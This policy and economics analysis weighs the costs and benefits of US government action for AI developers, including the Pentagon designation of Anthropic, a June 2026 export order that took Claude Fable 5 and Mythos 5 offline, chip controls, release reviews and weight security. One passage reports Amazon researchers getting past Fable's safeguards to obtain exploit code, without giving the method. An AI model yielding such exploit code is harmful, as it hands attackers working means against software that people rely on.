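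OpenAI's gain is hard to measure in money. If the deal had the same ceiling and length as the 2025 contract, it would add at most 0.25% to OpenAI's revenue. It may have been worth more for giving OpenAI access to classified systems that Anthropic had to leave, and for helping it avoid the punishment Anthropic received. Competitors could also win private customers who were nervous about Claude, as one did with the Food and Drug Administration contract.

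But agreeing to the Pentagon's terms didn't free OpenAI from other state control, such as the White House's say over its releases that summer. The deal may also have lost OpenAI some goodwill among its own researchers, since employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### The contract or the leverage

Losing the Pentagon contract mattered less to Anthropic than the government's leverage over its private customers and suppliers, above all Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the military. In the first half of 2026, the contract could have brought in at most $50 million, while Anthropic's sales through the three companies' marketplaces came to almost $8 billion. The three also supply and invest in Anthropic, so if they had obeyed Hegseth's post literally, it might have struggled to operate at all.

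The post had no legal basis for this. Lin found nothing in Section 3252 that let Hegseth order a general boycott, and government lawyers didn't defend one. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the lawyers told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work. They even said the Section 3252 designation didn't prevent a contractor from using Claude to write software for a Pentagon national security system.

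The threat still frightened customers. Three days after the post, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, warned their law firm's clients that the threat appeared to exceed the law but that officials could enforce it informally. They couldn't rule out a similar designation for companies that kept working with Anthropic. A contractor with billions of dollars in Pentagon sales could lose less money by changing its AI supplier than by taking those risks.

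A developer can't avoid this leverage just by refusing government work, because it comes from other companies' contracts. A developer that had never sold to the Pentagon would still depend on cloud companies that do. But refusing would make a dispute less likely, since the argument with Anthropic began over the terms of a contract.

Whether government business is worth having therefore depends on how much it raises the chance of a damaging dispute. Suppose it brings in $300 million a year, in line with Rao's "hundreds of millions," and a lasting boycott would cost Anthropic half of its $68 billion in annual revenue. If profit margins are similar, the business stops being worthwhile once it raises the yearly chance of such a boycott by about one percentage point. If a court stops the boycott after a month and customers return, the loss falls to about $2.8 billion and the threshold rises to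 about 11 points. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that quick access to the courts is worth more to a developer than the contract itself.

A government that badly wants a developer's model also depends on the developer. Weeks after the ban, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, and Amodei held talks at the White House about working together on it. According to news reports from about the same time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. A developer whose models were no better than its competitors' would probably have had much less bargaining power.

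Government business looks like a reasonable bet for a developer willing to allow every lawful use, since it brings modest revenue and useful approvals with few disputes. It is a much worse bet for a developer that intends to prohibit some uses. The Pentagon demanded new terms from Anthropic after the company had agreed on its limits early, then spent 18 months getting a clearance and built a special version of Claude. Investors fear the same hold-up problem from a government stake, though here the government wanted control over how it used the model rather than a share of the profits.

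## Do export controls cost developers more than they protect?

The Pentagon had to pressure Anthropic through other companies' contracts. The Commerce Department can act more directly, because export control law lets it restrict which foreigners may use a product. In June 2026, it used this power to take Anthropic's best model off the market for 19 days. But the department also limits sales of advanced chips to China, which probably helps American developers, since their Chinese rivals need those chips. The chip controls could easily be worth more to Anthropic than the June order cost it, though that depends on how well they work.

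### How export law reaches an AI model

Export controls mostly apply to goods that cross a border, such as machine tools or chips. They also apply to technology, meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled product. Because people can carry information out of the country in their heads, the deemed export rule treats sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A chip designer in California may need a license before showing certain designs to a Chinese engineer on a work visa. Foreigners with green cards are exempt.

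Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, fit this system fairly well, because anyone who has them can run the model anywhere. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Anthropic's customers, however, never receive the weights. They send text to computers running Claude and get text back. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote access to software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought it lacked that power.

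The department sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials often send these letters to chip suppliers about particular customers. Anthropic's letter covered all foreigners, including those living in the United States.

### Why a ban on foreigners affected everyone

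A developer can use internet addresses to guess where its users are, but not what citizenship they hold. Suppose a bank in Texas has 500 programmers who use Claude through one company account, and 20 of them are Indian citizens. Anthropic can't tell which of the bank's requests to refuse. If the bank has also put Claude into an app for its own customers, it may not know their citizenship either.

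Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Keeping them on would have preserved revenue from American customers but risked an export violation with every request, and willful violations can lead to prison.

Fortune (2026) described reports that the White House gave Anthropic just 90 minutes to comply with a vague order. With more notice, Anthropic could have asked large customers to certify who was using their accounts, or checked identity documents as banks do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need such controls. Much of the disruption to American customers therefore came from the short deadline, since a few weeks' notice might have let many of them keep access.

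### Nineteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking requests and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and shut off both models that day.

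According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, the letter's stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, cited media reports that Amazon took this finding to the White House, although according to some reports it went to Anthropic first. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors but also sells competing models, and two analysts told Roytburg that it might not mind a setback for Anthropic.

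The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling it. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially stop them from releasing new models.

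Anthropic then tested other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names eight that could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if the results are right, China already had a model that could write this code, so blocking Fable did not keep that ability from China, at least as far as Amazon's finding is concerned.

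The order makes more sense if officials feared something worse than what Amazon had found. They may have worried that someone could find a broader way around the safeguards and reach the full hacking ability of Mythos, although no tester had done so by the end of June. Another possible concern was distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a competitor's answers. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) mentions a Semafor report of suspicions that Chinese labs were doing this. Distillation hurts Anthropic's business as well as the country's lead, so an order that stopped it without cutting off everyone else might have helped the company.

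Security executives objected almost at once. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on June 14. Nearly 150 people had signed it two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They mainly argued that defenders need to find a network's flaws before attackers do, and that defenders use the same models to find them. Chris Wysopal, a signer who co-founded the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that people who find a way around a model's safeguards normally tell the developer and let it fix the problem.

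The episode reminded some critics of the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a munition. Fortune (2026) recounts how the cryptographer Adam Back printed three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt and encouraged people to wear it across the border. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. Fortune (2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that calls its product a munition in every press release will eventually meet a government that believes it. This criticism has some merit, but it would be bad if developers acted on it, because the easiest way to avoid such an order would be to say less about what a model can do.

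The order was also open to legal challenge. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter asking whether the department had followed the notice process that export law requires, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). The department lifted the order less than two weeks later, so a court had little time to decide whether use of a model by people abroad counts as an export.

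The government first relaxed the order on June 26, when it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and customers got the model back on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to provide the government with staff, computing power and earlier access to some future models. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

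### What the order cost Anthropic

Anthropic's run-rate revenue had just passed $47 billion when it launched Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. Nineteen days of sales at that rate come to about $2.4 billion. Anthropic lost at most that much in sales during the shutdown, unless its sales would otherwise have grown a lot in those weeks. Even at the $65 billion rate it reached by the end of July, the figure would be only $3.4 billion.

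The real loss was much smaller, because every other Claude model stayed on sale. The best estimate would be the upper bound multiplied by the two models' share of sales, but Anthropic has not published that share. Fable made up 11% of corporate spending on Anthropic's products two months after its release, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, gives 8% for July, based on billing data from companies that use Ramp's credit cards. The shares listed there add up to only 63%, so if the rest is spending Ramp could not assign to a model, Fable's share would be about 13%. These figures leave out Mythos 5, but few organizations could buy it.

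| What Anthropic might have lost | Revenue |
| --- | --- |
| All sales for 19 days | $2.4 billion |
| 11% of sales for 19 days | $270 million |
| The same, if Fable's users all switched to Claude Opus at half the price | $135 million |
| 1% of all sales for a year, from customers who left or split their orders | $680 million |
| 5% of all sales for a year | $3.4 billion |

The first three rows use the $47 billion rate and the last two use the third-quarter rate of $68 billion. The Opus row matters because many customers probably did switch to Opus, and they still paid Anthropic $25 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Fable. But a new model may attract more interest in its first month than later, in which case 11% is too low for June.

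A loss of $270 million would be about 2% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. The Financial Times story *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reported that revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Revenue for the quarter still beat expectations. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gave a forecast of $10.9 billion before the order, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put the result at more than $11.5 billion. Anthropic might have earned more without the order.

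Anthropic could have lost more money from customers losing confidence in it than from the shutdown itself. If customers moved 1% of their spending elsewhere for a year, the loss would be more than twice the $270 million. Customers abroad have the most reason to do this, because they have now seen Washington cut off a product they were paying for. Like companies worried about the Pentagon dispute, they could keep using Claude but move part of their work to another developer's model.

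So far, there is little sign of customers leaving. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that 43.5% of American businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points in a month. But a business that moved half its work to OpenAI would still count as an Anthropic customer, and the survey leaves out foreign companies, so it would miss most of the damage the order was likely to do. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, left its median forecast of Anthropic's revenue rate in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion after the order.

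Some of the costs continued after July 1. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers them instead, which makes Fable slightly worse for the programmers most likely to pay for it. Anthropic also has to pay for the staff and computing power it promised the government.

A second order could be much more expensive. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its S-1 that similar restrictions could last longer or apply to more models. A 90-day shutdown of models that bring in 30% of sales would cost Anthropic about $5 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. Customers might also be less forgiving of a second interruption.

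### The market that was already closed

American developers sell little in China, so an export control aimed only at China would cost them much less than June's worldwide order. Some of them chose not to sell there. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024. Anthropic already refused customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. A Chinese group can therefore no longer use Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example.

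Amodei wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars" of revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that means $300 million a year, it was about 9% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early and mid-2025. It would be only 0.4% at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, but that understates the loss because it leaves out any growth in the banned customers' spending. If they had increased their spending as fast as other customers, they would now bring in about $6 billion a year. Their spending probably wouldn't have grown that fast, because cheap Chinese models were improving quickly and the Chinese government wanted companies to use them.

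China also keeps American models out. Since 2023, companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public have had to register it with the internet regulator, and many must pass a security review. By the end of 2025, the regulator had accepted hundreds of Chinese services but none of the leading American ones. Even Apple, which sells millions of phones in China, turned to the Chinese company Alibaba for AI features there. If the United States lifted all its restrictions, OpenAI and Anthropic would still need Beijing's permission to sell to most Chinese consumers.

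Anthropic's S-1 warns that the US and China might each respond to the other's restrictions with more of their own. A developer has little left to lose in China, but it could lose customers in other countries that do a lot of business with China. Anthropic also disclosed that some users had got around its controls and that it had reported its own violations to the authorities. Even when the lost sales are small, a company has to keep spending money to find Chinese users and keep them out.

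### How chip controls can help American developers

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. A Chinese developer with fewer or slower chips has to train a smaller model or spend longer training, and it can serve fewer customers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

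Export controls may also leave more chips for American developers. Nvidia can't meet demand for its best chips, so a chip that doesn't go to Shanghai can go to a data center in Texas. Anthropic told investors that the controls had already affected how suppliers divide chips among countries. It is hard to know how much this affects the price Anthropic pays for computing, but the company spends so much on it that even a small saving would matter.

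The chip controls' effect on the price of AI models could matter more. Suppose a Chinese company with plenty of chips offered a model as good as Claude and forced Anthropic to cut its prices by 10%. Anthropic would lose $6.8 billion a year, about 25 times the estimated direct cost of the June order. The chip controls would offset that cost if they kept Anthropic's prices 0.4% higher for one year.

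That comparison assumes Chinese competition is what holds prices down. OpenAI and Google probably do more to limit what Anthropic can charge, and chip controls don't slow them. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* looked at platforms that give businesses access to many models, including Chinese ones. Only 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used such a platform in June 2026, up from 4.5% in January. But the median business using one spent about 23 times as much on AI per employee as the median business that bought AI, so Anthropic would not want to lose these customers.

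The main argument against chip controls is that they help China's own chipmakers. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on developing a better chip. The buyer's programmers also learn to write software for Huawei's chips, and after a few years they might not want to switch back. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said later that year that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

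Huang isn't a neutral judge, because he wants to sell chips to China, but the argument is serious. Its weakness is that China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022, and in 2025 it discouraged its companies from buying chips that Washington was willing to let them buy. Removing the controls would therefore not bring back all of Nvidia's Chinese customers. The controls on chipmaking machines also limit how many chips Huawei can have made, regardless of demand.

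Export controls could hold Chinese developers back for some years and then leave them with better chip suppliers of their own. The earlier years probably matter more to a frontier developer, because its models go out of date and its computing bills come due long before anyone knows how good Chinese chips will be in 2035. A long-term shareholder or the US government might give more weight to the later years.

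### Paying for permission to export

Export controls have imposed more direct costs on Nvidia than on any AI developer. In April 2025, the government required a license to export the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licenses. AMD, a smaller chipmaker, accepted the same terms. On December 8, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25%.

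The 15% deal had at least two legal problems. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In 1998, the Supreme Court used this clause to strike down a harbor charge on exporters because it depended on the value of the cargo instead of the services the harbor provided. The 15% payment looks similar because it also depends on the value of the goods sold. The 2018 export control law also bars the government from charging a fee for considering a license application. Nvidia couldn't get the licenses without agreeing to pay, which weakens any defense that the company had consented.

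In January 2026, the administration found a different way to collect the 25%, by putting a tariff of that size on imports of certain advanced chips and exempting most of those that stay in the country. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and the new export rules require a laboratory in the United States to test an H200 before it goes to China, so Nvidia has to import the chip and pay the tariff before exporting it. This is formally an import tax, which the Constitution allows. A court might still call it an export tax because of who actually pays it, but Nvidia has little reason to sue, since paying the tariff lets it sell in a large market again.

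The payments were tiny at first, mainly because China didn't cooperate. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter after the August deal, 15% of which would be $7.5 million. In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that it still had no revenue from H200 sales in China and didn't know whether Beijing would let the chips in.

The precedent could matter for AI developers too. Suppose the Commerce Department again required a license for foreigners to use Fable, and offered Anthropic one in return for 25% of its foreign sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of every dollar of revenue on serving customers. After paying that and the government's share, it would have about 60 cents of each foreign dollar left, so it would probably accept. But it spends most of that money on its next models, and its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter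 was only 15%, so the 25% charge would exceed its margin on the average foreign sale.

Anthropic might also have less constitutional protection than Nvidia. The ban on export taxes refers to "articles," which courts have generally taken to mean goods, and it isn't clear that answering a question for a customer in Paris counts as exporting goods.

Charging for licenses gives officials much the same bad incentive as trading permits for shares, since broader rules would make more companies pay. And if a chip or model is dangerous in Chinese hands, giving the Treasury a quarter of the price doesn't reduce the danger. Nobody has reported that the administration asked Anthropic for money in June, but a developer that needed its best model back within days would have found it hard to refuse.

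## Does state support make up for regulation and security duties?

The June export order was unusually harsh. Most of the burdens governments place on developers are more routine, such as a delay before a release, a report to a regulator or a background check on a new engineer. Governments also help developers with land, permits and tax relief, and OpenAI has wanted more help. This support is probably worth more than the rules have cost so far, but much of it goes to data center owners, and nobody has estimated some of the largest costs.

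### A voluntary review

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on release review, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The order states that it does not create a mandatory license.

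The 30 days run before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, although law firms such as Fenwick described them as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order 06.02.2026* (2026).

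OpenAI went through a similar process before the government had written the rules. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26, OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies that the government had approved, though Altman wrote that it had planned an open launch that day. The Commerce Department's testing center examined the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on July 9, 13 days later than planned.

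OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that going along with it was the best path to a broad release within weeks. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published by Lawfare in October, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner had argued this at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step amounts to a license, but officials now set the standard a model must meet, influence who gets it first and affect when everyone else does. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration forced Anthropic's models off the market, which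 gave OpenAI good reason to pay attention. In June, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose politics differ considerably from those of the Center for American Progress, also concluded that the arrangement was de facto licensing.

The argument is persuasive about GPT-5.6, because OpenAI wanted to launch it and didn't. A developer with a less capable model, or one willing to risk a dispute with the administration, might not have to wait. A real license might be better for business, because an ordinary licensing law has published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. But the administration finished its framework in August without publishing it, and the order gives developers no rights they can enforce in court.

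Government contracts could make it harder for developers to refuse the government's review of their AI models. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, compares the review with FedRAMP, a security program for cloud services that began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to federal agencies and was later written into law. An agency could first give extra credit to suppliers whose models have been reviewed, then refuse to buy from the others. Taking part may also benefit developers by reassuring private customers.

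### What a month's delay costs

A delay matters more for an AI model than for most products because rivals soon release better models. Suppose a new model would add $500 million a month to a developer's sales until rivals overtake it four months later. If the rivals' release dates don't change, a one-month delay would reduce the added sales from $2 billion to $1.5 billion.

| Wait before release | Sales lost from a four-month model | Share of the model's added sales |
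| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | $233 million | 12% |
| 30 days | $500 million | 25% |
| 90 days | $1.5 billion | 75% |

If the model stayed ahead for a year, a 30-day wait would still cost $500 million, but that would be only about 8% of what the model would have added. Training costs the same in both cases, so a shorter lead leaves less time to earn that money back.

The loss could be much smaller than this. A developer can give the government access to a model while doing its own safety testing, which takes weeks anyway. It can also use the model for its own research during the review. If every leading developer waits 30 days, none of them falls behind a domestic competitor, though they may lose some ground to Chinese developers and others outside the review.

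The loss could also be larger if the review stops work on the next model. If a company that releases a model every four months can keep working during a one-month review, each model arrives a month late, but it still releases three a year. If it has to wait, it releases one every five months, or 2.4 a year, and falls further behind with each release.

OpenAI lost at most about $1.4 billion in revenue from the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6, which is its total sales over that period at its third-quarter rate. The actual loss was probably a small fraction of that, because OpenAI kept selling older models and most subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever model they use. GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle version, performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, so the delay may even have preserved a little revenue, because customers who would have switched kept paying the higher price for two more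 weeks.

Falling behind rivals seems to matter more than missing a release date. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. A review that delayed one company but cleared its competitor could therefore cost the delayed company far more than a review that delayed both. Conner warns that a president could use reviews this way, perhaps to help a company in which the president's family had invested.

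### Europe, California and New York

The state laws and the EU AI Act mostly require developers to write down how they manage serious risks, tell the authorities when something goes wrong and keep their models secure. The laws differ mainly in who has to comply and what happens if they don't.

| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties | Main duties | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Those whose models pose "systemic risk," presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its computers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
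| California's SB 53 | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies as in California | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

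The American fines are tiny for a large developer like Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The European fine could be much larger. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, and a fine in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion. That is more than half of its adjusted operating profit for the third quarter.

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to impose these fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also demand access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks and, as a last resort, remove the model from the European market. But the Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice," and it may not have the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommended at least 160 people to supervise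 general-purpose models by 2030. For now, a developer that answers the Commission's questions has little reason to expect the maximum fine.

Rules for developers' customers could also affect sales. A European bank may put off using a model to judge loan applications if it doesn't know what the law will require. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for such high-risk uses until December 2027. The delay saves the bank some work but prolongs its uncertainty.

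There is no reliable public estimate of what it costs a frontier developer to comply with any of the three laws. Many of the duties overlap, and the leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks and testing their models. Compliance probably adds lawyers, documents and some delay, an expense that would be small next to their spending on computing.

### Guarding the weights

A competitor who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. Protecting the weights from ordinary criminals takes good passwords, encryption and careful monitoring. A foreign intelligence service can also bribe an employee, tamper with hardware before delivery or use software flaws that nobody else knows about.

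In 2024 RAND, a think tank that often works for the US government, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five levels of protection. The highest is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report listed 38 ways to steal weights and advised developers to keep fewer copies, give fewer people access to them and watch for disloyal insiders. According to the report, protection from the most capable states would take years of further investment.

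One of the better defenses against model theft is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte. A thief could copy that in a little over two hours over a gigabit-per-second line, but would need three months at a megabit per second. A developer can't slow every line this much, because it also has to send answers to customers. So it has to separate the computers that hold the weights from everything else and check what passes between them.

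RAND gave no total cost for the highest security level, and developers don't publish their security budgets. The main cost may come from slower research rather than guards and locks. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026. If 5% of that were wasted because strict security made researchers wait for approval or kept them from examining a model directly, the company would lose almost $1 billion a year at that rate of spending.

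Some developers will accept a large cost for better security without a state order. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks on November 30 to improve its protections, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. In the four-month example, six weeks would account for about a third of the model's added sales.

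### Who may work there

Vetting staff could be even more expensive, because many of the best researchers are foreign. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied papers from a leading AI conference, found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had gone to college in China, and 37% in the United States. These figures include universities as well as companies, and some researchers have since become American citizens. Still, a US security clearance normally requires citizenship, so requiring one for work on frontier models would exclude a large part of the workforce.

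A narrower rule would do less damage. A developer could let a small vetted team handle the weights while everyone else used the model through a controlled connection. Researchers who study a model's inner workings would probably suffer most, because they need the weights themselves.

A developer that screens staff by citizenship on its own initiative risks breaking American law, which generally forbids employers to reject people because of their citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023, the Justice Department sued SpaceX for refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum, although SpaceX said that export rules left it no choice. The department later dropped the case. A clear government rule on who may handle model weights would make hiring harder, but companies would at least know what they can lawfully do.

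Background checks also take time. A researcher with an offer to start at Google immediately may not wait six months for state approval. The government would help developers if it ran the checks quickly and shared what it knew about foreign spies, because a company can't investigate a job applicant the way an intelligence agency can.

### A request to stop research

A government can also ask a developer not to research a subject. According to Digg's summary of a New York Times story from early December 2026, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

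On December 5, the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks. The statement didn't announce a pause. The companies may have refused one, accepted a narrower version or still been negotiating.

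The NSA has good reason to worry, since someone who learns of a weakness before banks and governments replace their systems can read other people's secrets. It also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. It had a similar dispute with academics in the late 1970s, when the government imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's encryption device, then withdrew the order after an outcry. Researchers later agreed that they could voluntarily show the agency their papers before publishing.

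A pause limited to cryptography would cost the companies little revenue, because neither sells attacks on encryption. A broader pause would cost them more. Models can find weaknesses in encryption largely because they are good at mathematics and programming, which customers pay for, so a rule against models that can break codes could end up blocking better models in general. A pause could also deter researchers who want to publish their work. Nobody has published an estimate of either effect.

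### Land, electricity and taxes

State help matters most for data centers, which need a lot of land and power. In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centers. Trump also ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the federal energy regulator to write rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid faster.

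The land is probably worth little compared with the time saved by faster permits. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter. If faster permits had made enough long-term capacity available, and multi-year contracts were 30% cheaper, the company would have saved $1.5 billion that quarter. But faster permits don't supply the turbines and transformers a data center needs, and the owners of new data centers will keep some of the saving as long as computing power is scarce.

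Tax relief is easier to measure. The tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year they start using it. Chips would otherwise take about six tax years to deduct. On $10 billion of chips, the deduction saves $2.1 billion at the 21% tax rate either way, but taking it all at once is worth roughly $260 million more, assuming money today is worth 8% more than money next year. OpenAI can't use most of this relief yet because it has no profits to tax. Amazon and Microsoft can, and may pass on some of the benefit through lower prices.

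States also give up sales tax. Virginia's exemption saved data center companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state legislature's audit commission. Most of those data centers were not running frontier AI, so this figure doesn't show how much a frontier developer saved.

Public research contracts add little state support, because the Pentagon agreements of 2025 were small and Anthropic is the one providing support on the Genesis Mission.

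### The dispute over a backstop

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that the company hoped banks, private equity and perhaps the government would help pay for its chips. She called the government's part a "backstop," or guarantee, that would make borrowing cheaper. Many people took this as a request for a bailout. Friar wrote that evening that the word "backstop" had muddied the point and that OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

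Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. The company had discussed guarantees for chip factories, which Altman considered different because the whole country might want more such factories. But in a letter to the White House on October 27, OpenAI had also asked for a 35% tax credit for chip factories to be extended to AI data centers. On a $10 billion data center, the credit would be worth up to $3.5 billion, far more than any of the tax relief described above.

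A guarantee changes who loses money when a borrower can't pay. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion and has a 5% chance each year of defaulting, in which case the lender would lose half the loan.

1. The expected loss is 5% of $5 billion, or $250 million a year. The lender wants to recover that, plus something extra for taking the risk, so it charges 8%, or $800 million.
2. The government promises to cover the loss. The loan is now almost as safe as a Treasury bond, so the lender charges 4.5%, or $450 million.
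3. The developer saves $350 million a year. Taxpayers take on the expected loss of $250 million and the uncertainty that the lender wanted extra payment for.

The guarantee doesn't make the data center less likely to fail. In most years it costs taxpayers nothing, which makes it look free, but in a bad year it costs them $5 billion. That year would probably come during a slump in AI, when the government was also collecting less tax. The government could charge a fee of $250 million a year to cover the average loss, and the developer would still save $100 million. But if the developer does very well, taxpayers get only the fee, which is one reason a government might want shares in return.

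Guarantees also encourage companies to build too much. A lender that will be repaid either way has little reason to ask whether enough customers will want the computing power. In 2009, the Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt two years later and left taxpayers to cover nearly all of it.

### Whether rules protect the largest companies

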